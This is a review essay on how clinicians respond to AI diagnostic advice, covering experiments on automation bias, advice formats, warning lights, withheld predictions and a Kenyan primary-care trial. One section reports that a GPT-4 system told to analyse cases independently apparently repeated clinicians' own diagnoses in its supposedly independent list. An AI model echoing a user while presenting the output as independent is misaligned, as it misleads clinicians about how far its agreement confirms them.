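Doctors did much worse in an earlier experiment. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had only simulated one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced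 radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and advice from systematically biased models. According to Bokov and colleagues' summary, the biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The Lahore trial shows that wrong advice can do damage even when doctors have trained for it and choose whether to look at it.

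Experience partly protected Dratsch's radiologists, but it doesn't always protect doctors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. An average over all the readers would have hidden this difference. The best readers had less to learn from the software, and it could lead them to abandon moreRight judgments because they made more of them to begin with.

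Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as AI advice. Inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general readiness to take advice.

### Tumour-cell estimates against the clock

Dratsch's radiologists gave only one answer per mammogram, so it is unknown which of them would have been right without the suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues collected an unaided and an assisted tumour-cell estimate for each image from their 28 participants, almost all of them qualified pathologists. They used a working model rather than planting errors. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

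The participants made 560 estimates with the software's help. In 67 of these, they switched to the software's side of the 25% threshold after being on the other side without it. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38, or 7% of all the estimates. By this measure, the software did slightly more harm than good, but the average error across all estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. This was possible because most changes were too small to cross the threshold.

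Participants mostly compromised between their own earlier estimate and the software's. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the participant's estimate and 0.44 on the software's. For example, if an image contains 18% tumour cells, and a pathologist would have estimated 20% but the software gives 40%, her final estimate might be near 30%. She would have rejected the software's number, but it would still have moved her to the wrong side of the threshold. A sample with too few tumour cells can make a genetic test miss a mutation, and an overestimate would let such a sample be tested.

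To simulate time pressure, the researchers put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, and participants moved further towards the software's estimates overall. With only 19 cases in each condition, the difference in error size is suggestive at best. Pathologists are also more likely to feel rushed by a pile of waiting samples than by a clock on each one.

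Participants who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the software. This protects them from its errors but can also lead them to ignore correct advice.

### Persuasion and shared error

When a doctor and the software give the same wrong diagnosis, the software's answer may have swayed the doctor, or both may have reached it independently, perhaps because the patient's symptoms were misleading. Hiding the software's answer would have helped only in the first case.

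In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four senior and four junior pathologists each judged 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI model's help and once without, with four weeks between the rounds. One task was to decide whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ. When a pathologist agrees with a wrong AI answer, her unaided answer shows whether she made the same mistake without the AI.

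The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it. Over 5,264 pairs of judgments, that means about 880 wrong answers without the AI and about 440 with it. These totals don't show how often the AI misled the pathologists. It could have led them to correct 450 wrong answers and change 10 right answers to wrong ones, or to correct 800 and change 360. Either would leave about 440 errors.

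The eight pathologists also agreed with one another more often when they had the AI. Their agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is what chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Since accuracy rose as well, much of the added agreement must have been on the right answer. But hospitals use second readers to catch the first reader's mistakes, and two pathologists who consult the same AI are more likely to make the same mistake.

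Another way to estimate shared error is to generate the advice without showing it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did this with 13 family doctors in Spain. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but a computer chose at random whether the doctor could see them. The assistant's wrong suggestions were its own errors, not ones planted for the experiment.

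The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The doctors could see it in 51 of these, and their first-choice diagnosis matched it in 29, or 57%. In the other 47, the suggestion was hidden, but the doctors' first choice was the same wrong diagnosis in 19, or 40%. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches in the first group would have happened even if the suggestion had been hidden, which leaves about 8 that it might explain.

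Those 8 could easily be due to chance (P = 0.09). They also might not be 8 extra mistakes, because a doctor who swaps one wrong diagnosis for the assistant's wrong diagnosis adds a match but not an error. The two sets of consultations also involved different cases and conversations. When doctors could see the assistant, the questions it suggested could change what the patient said, and therefore what the assistant suggested later.

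The assistant's design helps explain the high rate of shared error. It had access to the conversation but not to the patient's case file, so when the doctor forgot to ask a question, neither of them had the answer. An assistant that depends on the doctor's questions is a poor check on what the doctor overlooks, though its prompts for further questions could partly make up for this.

The assistant also helped doctors reach the right diagnosis. They could give up to three final answers, and these included the right diagnosis in 75% of consultations when doctors could see the assistant and 62% when they couldn't. The share of correct first choices rose from 48% to 57%, but this increase was less certain. Doctors can add the assistant's idea to a list more easily than they can replace their own first choice with it. At least one author was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.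 Neither group could consult the other reference material doctors would normally have.

Shared error also affects how to read the Lahore result, because the trial had no group without advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis on her own might get it right with correct advice and still miss it with flawed advice. The group given flawed advice would then score lower, even though that advice hadn't changed her mind. The 14-point gap therefore mixes the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. So does the gap in Dratsch's experiment, which compared right suggestions with wrong ones.

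Experiments that include an unaided baseline give better evidence that wrong advice does outright harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved accuracy and wrong advice lowered it below the baseline. Roy and colleagues mention older research in which wrong computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified without help. Rosbach's 38 harmful changes also support this. Wrong advice does therefore change some doctors' answers, but a simple count of how often doctors agree with it will exaggerate the effect.

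Users may be unable to say whether the AI helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students could not reliably tell when the AI had helped them and when it had harmed them. They had far less experience than the doctors in the other studies, so practising clinicians may be better at this.

### Right advice left unused

Doctors can also lose accuracy by failing to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual references alone or those references plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 26 of the physicians were fully qualified and 24 were in specialist training, and that they had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median reasoning score was 76% with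 the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

In McDuff and colleagues' test of AMIE on difficult published cases, physicians who used AMIE also scored below AMIE alone, though Bokov and colleagues describe the results as strong.

Some of the doctors probably saw the right answers and rejected them, but others may never have seen them. Rosbach and colleagues noticed that their pathologists seemed reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the software was right. In Goh's trial, the physicians had access to a model but may not have asked it the right question or read the whole reply. A physician who asks only about a drug's side effects won't find out that the model would have suggested a different disease.

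The scoring may also explain some of the gap. Goh and colleagues gave marks for the diagnosis, the supporting and opposing findings, and the next steps. A language model can list every relevant finding in seconds, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave out the obvious ones. A doctor could therefore accept the model's diagnosis and still score lower than the model.

A doctor who rejects even a little of an accurate tool's good advice can end up less accurate than the tool. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers, adding 4.5 errors. To match the software's accuracy, she would have to correct 4.5 of its 10 mistakes, nearly half. This gets harder as the software improves, because the same 5% rejection rate adds more errors while fewer mistakes are left to correct.

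Some researchers have begun to ask whether doctors should stay involved at all. An essay in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, argued that human oversight of AI might make care worse for some patients, according to Medical Economics. The experiments above give that idea some support, but mostly from written cases. These cases give the software the relevant facts in clear prose, the form it handles best, and don't require it to notice that a patient looks frightened or is breathing too fast.

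Doctors made good use of the advice in other experiments. Guo's pathologists halved their errors with it. Bokov and colleagues report that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care in a 2025 trial, though they took longer, and that physicians in a 2026 trial made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional references. The physicians did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Cusacovich and colleagues interpret the recent evidence as a sign that the benefit may depend on training or on how the doctor and the model work together, not simply on access to the model.

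### Written cases and real patients

In the Lahore trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong. The researchers chose that rate, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT misleads doctors at work. By the arithmetic above, top-choice accuracy was about 62% on cases with wrong recommendations and 90.5% on the others. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, and doctors responded to each kind in the same way as in the trial, overall accuracy would be about 89%, only slightly below the 90.5% expected if every recommendation were right.

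But doctors who rarely meet an error would probably be less watchful, so their accuracy on flawed cases could be well below 62%. The trial also doesn't show whether doctors would be better off without ChatGPT, because that depends on how accurate they are without advice. If their accuracy without advice were 80%, for example, the same figures imply they would do better with ChatGPT as long as fewer than roughly a third of its recommendations were wrong.

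A mistake on a written case harms nobody. With a real patient, fear of the consequences might make a doctor more careful, but it might also make her reluctant to reject a recommendation that a lawyer could later find in the records. Written cases also lack the usual pressures of a clinic. The Lahore doctors had more than twelve minutes per case and no other patients waiting.

The doctor in a written case also has no access to the patient. If she doubts the software's suggestion of a heart attack, she can't ask the woman again when the pain began, examine her legs for signs of a clot or wait for a blood test. These are some of the most effective ways to catch a wrong diagnosis, so written cases may make wrong advice look more dangerous than it is in practice. They may also understate the contribution of the doctor, who normally collects the facts that the software uses. Cusacovich's simulated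 patients could answer questions, but the doctors couldn't order scans or laboratory tests.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors treating real patients relied too much on a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes alone which consultations PreA had assisted, and did little better than chance. They concluded that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about copying, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored PreA when it was right. A comparison of whole groups would probably miss a few patients whose diagnosis PreA had changed for the worse.

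## Experiments on how the choice is presented

Late in 2025, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without advice. The others saw advice from the language model GPT-4, given as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave it as their own answer well over half the time. Those who saw a single wrong diagnosis repeated it less than a third of the time, whether or not it came with reasoning.

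### One diagnosis, a list of five or written reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) took the cases for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* from the Image Challenge in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The original puzzles are multiple-choice, but the researchers had the radiologists type a diagnosis. They assigned the radiologists to the four groups at random and left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. The advice could pair a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis, or a wrong explanation with a correct diagnosis.

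| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases with the right diagnosis first | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Adherence, wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Adherence, wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
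| Adherence, right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Adherence, right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy compared with no advice | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

For the list, adherence means giving the diagnosis listed first. Only the reasoning group clearly did better than the 24 radiologists who received no advice (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Chance could explain the smaller gains in the other two groups.

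One of the cases shows what each format gave a radiologist to check. A 59-year-old woman had pain in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The single-diagnosis advice was metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly from a melanoma there. The list omitted melanoma and put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory condition, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. The reasoning was that the years of blindness suggested an old problem in the eye, which led to a diagnosis of melanoma. A radiologist could compare that step with the patient's history.

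At 240 words a minute, the single diagnosis takes about 16 seconds to read and either of the longer formats around 50. The extra time is small for a difficult scan, but a radiologist with a hundred scans to report would spend nearly an hour more reading advice.

### Why a list might make wrong advice harder to reject

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others. They borrow this idea from research on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a problem. That research suggests that the more causes a diagram shows, the less likely people are to think of a missing one.

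The experiment didn't test this explanation, because every list had five entries. The researchers could have tested it by showing different radiologists lists of two, five or eight diagnoses with the same one at the top, and counting how many radiologists typed a diagnosis that wasn't listed.

The explanation also covers only some of the errors. The top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. In three of these, the right diagnosis was listed second, so a radiologist who gave the top answer hadn't overlooked a missing diagnosis. In the other four, the right diagnosis was absent, and the list's appearance of completeness might have done some harm.

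The ranking may matter more. In the eye case, the list called metastatic carcinoma the "Best Fit" and gave a reason against each of the other four. A radiologist might think the software had already ruled out the alternatives. With a single diagnosis, she would have to think of the alternatives herself, which might lead her to one the software had missed. If this is right, an unranked list, or one that gives the evidence for each condition without choosing between them, might work better, but the experiment didn't include either.

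The high adherence may also have more ordinary explanations. The three formats came from different prompts, so GPT-4 made different numbers of mistakes, and on different cases. It gave seven wrong top diagnoses in the list format, five wrong single diagnoses and four wrong diagnoses with reasoning. One or two cases with a particularly tempting wrong answer could change the adherence percentages a lot.

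The radiologists also did not record an answer before they saw the advice, so adherence includes wrong answers that they would have given anyway. If half of them would have made the list's mistakes unaided, but only a fifth would have made the mistakes in the single-diagnosis format, the advice would account for 13 to 30 percentage points of the adherence to the list and 5 to 11 points of the adherence to the single diagnosis. The list would still look worse, but by much less than the gap between 80% and 31%. Spitzer and colleagues have made their data public, and the answers of the group without advice could show how tempting each mistake was.

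The differences in accuracy are also hard to attribute to format. GPT-4's reasoning led to the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, while the first diagnosis on its list was right in 65%. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list, but the 15-point difference in the accuracy of the advice could explain the whole gap.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference by looking only at cases in which the diagnoses and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, radiologists were correct 77.6% of the time without advice, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list, so reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the high scores suggest that the advice was right in nearly all of them. The comparison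 therefore shows that a list does no obvious harm when the advice is good, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad.

In another analysis, the researchers kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a correct answer were still highest with reasoning, at about 1.7 times those for the single diagnosis and 2.8 times those for the list. However, the adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses alike, though some are much easier to spot than others.

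Two of the researchers' own results cast doubt on their belief that reasoning helps because doctors can check it. Radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often when they saw only a diagnosis as when they also saw the reasoning behind it. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was flawed, 94.0% of answers still matched the advice, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound. If radiologists had relied on the reasoning to judge the diagnosis, the flaws should have led some of them to reject it. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and didn't read the rest closely.

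LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, warned in a press statement that short answers and lists without explanations can lead to misplaced confidence. The warning about short answers doesn't match the adherence figures, and the lists in the experiment did include a reason for each diagnosis.

AI explanations can also persuade people who can't check them. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which people without medical training judged whether photographs of moles showed cancer. Several kinds of explanation made them more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive. Unlike a radiologist, most patients can't compare an explanation with the scan, so they can only judge whether it sounds sensible.

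### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

Software can also ask for the doctor's diagnosis before it shows its own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 US clinicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. Each worked through up to six written cases in an hour, with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate on diagnosis.

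In one group, the clinician pasted the case into the system and saw five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the other, the clinician first answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and those answers. The system returned its own analysis, a table showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and comments on each diagnosis. The clinician could then revise the answers or keep them.

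Clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The researchers used the marking scheme from Goh's trial, so these are scores for reasoning, not percentages of patients correctly diagnosed. Chance could explain the difference between the two orders, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of the AI going second to 7.6 in favour of it going first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

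The 75% came from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI second, not from a separate group. Their rise to 82% therefore includes anything they gained from looking at the case again. A fairer test would have asked some clinicians to review their answers without the AI. A second look may explain part of the gain but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient. On these, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI gave its answer first (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). Clinicians may be reluctant to change an answer they have already written down. They may also tend to adopt the AI's answer when they see it first, which would have raised their scores in this trial because the AI was good, averaging 87% on its own. The trial doesn't show which order would be better with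 a weaker system.

The recorded first answers show how advice changed individual decisions. When clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice and then again afterward, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. Most of the rest didn't change. These changes can't be counted when clinicians see the advice first. A hospital that showed the advice first might get slightly better decisions, but it would lose the evidence of whether its doctors could still make them alone.

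Clinicians also took slightly longer per case when they answered before the AI (688 seconds) than when they answered after it (631 seconds), though the difference could be chance. Six clinicians in the slower group hadn't followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Without those six, the gap was 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour for a doctor with 20 such cases in a day.

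Both groups did better than the physicians in Goh's trial, who worked on the same cases but gained little from an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design. That design ensured that every clinician gave the model the whole case and saw a full answer. But experience may also have helped, since about a third of Goh's physicians had never used a language model, compared with 8% of Everett's clinicians.

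### When the AI repeats the doctor's diagnoses

A second opinion is most useful if it doesn't depend on the first. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but when they read the transcripts, they suspected it hadn't.

To check, they sampled 58 consultations with the system on two of the six cases, half from each group. They counted how often all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. When the clinician had answered first, this happened in 14 of 29 consultations (48%). They also compared lists the AI had produced before any clinician answered with initial diagnoses from clinicians in the other group. All three diagnoses appeared in only 1 of these 29 lists (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

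The 3% figure better indicates how often the AI would agree with a clinician whose answers it hadn't received. The much higher figure suggests that the AI was copying, or at least relying heavily on, what the clinician had typed. The difference is too large to dismiss easily, even though the researchers only thought of this analysis after seeing the transcripts, based it on two cases, and used another language model to decide whether two diagnoses meant the same thing.

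Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's chest pain comes from a heart attack, pericarditis or a strained muscle, and types all three into the system. If the AI repeats them, they take up three of the five places on its list and leave two for anything she hasn't thought of. A clot in the lungs might have been fourth on the AI's own list but now doesn't appear. She may also become more confident in her three diagnoses because the AI seems to have reached them independently.

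Copying also affects measurements of reliance. An AI that copies the doctor's mistakes will rarely disagree with her, so there will be few overrides of wrong suggestions and few switches to count. A hospital could take the high agreement as a sign that both were usually right.

In principle, the software could fix this by sending the model only the patient's case, saving the resulting list, and passing on the doctor's answers afterwards. The first list would then be independent of what she typed, which telling the model to ignore her answers evidently doesn't guarantee. This would require a second request, which might add a few seconds.

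Lawyers could run into the same problem. A lawyer who asks a model to confirm that the period in "within 30 days of notice" starts on receipt of the notice reveals which reading she prefers. Everett's trial involved only clinicians, so it can't show how often a model would agree with her.

### Accuracy figures and traffic-light warnings

Doctors might reject more wrong advice if the software warned them about it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in their 2026 Lahore trial with 72 physicians trained in using language models. The physicians worked through six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to see the recommendations alone and the others to see them with two cues.

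One cue, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, included to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. The other was a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a percentage with a red, orange or green light. The system calculated this rating by averaging the confidence ratings of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1).

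According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80% and give a red light, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 88% average 91% and give an orange one. A recommendation with a red light can therefore still be more likely right than wrong. If a rating of 80% is accurate, four out of five such recommendations are right.

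Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result, posted as a preprint in June 2026, is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

The lights could have raised the average score across the six cases in two ways. Red lights may have led physicians to reject wrong recommendations, and orange or green lights may have led them to trust correct recommendations that they would otherwise have ignored. The trial also tested the two cues together, so either might have caused most of the increase. The general accuracy figure is much easier to provide because it is the same for every patient.

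The gain is not directly comparable with the 14-point gap in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, so the two figures are not evidence that warnings undo about half the damage from wrong advice. The earlier trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, while both groups in the later trial saw the same mixture. The later trial also used a newer model and different physicians.

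The cues show the physician which recommendations to check, but not what is wrong with them. A red light beside "heart attack" doesn't suggest a clot instead. To act on the warning, she has to go back to the patient's symptoms and think of an alternative. This may be helpful, because she has less to copy. The light takes a second to read, and most of the extra time is spent on the checking it prompts. Both groups had about 75 minutes for the six cases, as in the earlier Lahore trial, so neither worked under the time pressure of a clinic.

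False reassurance is a bigger worry. If all three models make the same mistake, the light beside a wrong diagnosis could be green, and the physician might check the diagnosis less carefully than with no light at all. The panel kept a standard safety warning even beside a green light, presumably for this reason. GPT-5.1 was also rating recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted the errors, and other language models may recognise a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes by itself, because models trained on similar texts are likely to share some natural mistakes.

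Warnings would also be less reliable where mistakes are rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, there are 40 justified red lights and 5 unjustified ones. If only 5 of the 100 are wrong, there are 4 justified red lights and 9 or 10 unjustified ones. The share of red lights that are justified would fall from about nine in ten to about three in ten. Physicians who see mostly unjustified red lights may start ignoring them.

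### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

Software can withhold a doubtful prediction and ask the clinician to decide alone, instead of showing the prediction with a warning. Developers often estimate the benefit in simulations that combine the software's answers on the cases it keeps with clinicians' unaided answers on the rest. This method assumes that knowing the software has declined to answer doesn't change how clinicians decide.

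*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which leaves the body short of oxygen. It can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or any combination of these. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions about every patient.

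The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, an AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant that the patient probably had it. Three of these cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had identified as likely to do harm. A random half of the clinicians saw these predictions. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of these predictions, but still saw the model's scores for the remaining conditions.

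The table covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the number of extra missed treatments. Clinicians failed to give about 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 when they had no AI, which is the figure a simulation would have assumed. Overall accuracy rose only from 50% to 55%, although the remaining gap from the 62% achieved without AI could be due to chance.

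The paper's title says that selective prediction "increases false negatives", meaning missed conditions or treatments. That is true compared with having no AI, but the rate of missed treatments was almost the same whether wrong predictions were withheld (42%) or shown (41%). A hospital that already uses such a model would therefore lose little by hiding its wrong predictions, if it could identify them, and would avoid some unnecessary treatment. A hospital without AI would have more reason to worry about adopting selective prediction.

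Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. When the model gives no score for a condition, clinicians may assume that the patient doesn't have it. They may also give more weight to the conditions that the model did score, since these come to mind more easily. For example, if the model rates heart failure as likely and leaves pneumonia to the clinician, she may treat only the heart failure, even though the patient also needs antibiotics for pneumonia.

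The first explanation is a little surprising, because the clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction meant neither yes nor no before continuing. They also had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient, so they can't have forgotten about pneumonia. Hospital software might not require those ratings, so omissions could be more common there.

Withheld predictions seemed to affect clinicians less if they had used decision-support software before. Their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the other clinicians. People may learn with experience how to interpret a withheld prediction. However, the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small to separate these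 explanations.

The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. But tiredness would have affected both AI groups, so it doesn't easily explain why only one of them gave more unneeded treatments. The median clinician finished the whole survey in 20 minutes with withheld predictions and 19 minutes without them. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model withheld a prediction.

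Withholding a prediction protects the clinician from a wrong answer but also deprives her of a right one. Few correct predictions were lost in this experiment because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose what to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. Software in clinical use has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would hide more correct predictions and still show some wrong ones that it had rated as likely to be right. The 42% also comes from patients for whom missing a treatment may be worse than giving an unnecessary one, since delaying antibiotics can be dangerous in severe pneumonia. Accepting more missed treatments to avoid unnecessary ones might be worthwhile for a mild condition with a risky treatment.

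## Records of what clinicians did with alerts in daily care

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes during patient visits. It responds to what the clinician has already written, and the clinician makes every final decision. Unlike experiments with written cases, Penda's records show what clinicians do with the tool's advice when real patients are waiting.

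### Green, yellow and red

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, spend another under supervision, and then see patients on their own. In the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

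*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the three signals. Green is a check mark that means the model found no problem. Yellow is a ringing bell that signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Only red interrupts the officer, with a pop-up that she has to view and acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her plan as it was. If she changes the plan, the model checks it again, and the colour may turn yellow or green.

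A yellow alert can still lead to an important diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow message advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong.

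Penda had to adjust the threshold between yellow and red alerts. In early tests, missing parts of a patient's history triggered too many red alerts. Penda relaxed this rule because following it would have changed how officers took notes too drastically, but missing vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate, still triggered a red alert. Because of another fault, acknowledging a red alert could start a new check on an unfinished note, which could produce another red alert.

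### Treatment failure in the 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Physicians who didn't know the patient's group judged each reported event.

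Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with the tool. But the trial's main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means 23% lower odds. The 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included 1, the value for no difference. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted figure and not the raw counts.

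The raw rates pool all patients, while the adjusted ratio accounts for the clinic and officer each patient saw. The two can point in opposite directions if the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as this invented example shows.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
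| Failures at both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic but looks worse overall because most patients treated with it attended clinic A, where failures are common with or without it. Adjusting for clinic would give an odds ratio of about 0.75.

Patients in the real trial were also unevenly divided between the two groups at some clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the raw and adjusted results differ, but this imbalance is a likely reason. The adjustment also relied on little data, since there were only 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they aren't independent confirmations because the statistical model pulls each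 clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A large effect in either direction is unlikely given these results, but a small benefit remains possible.

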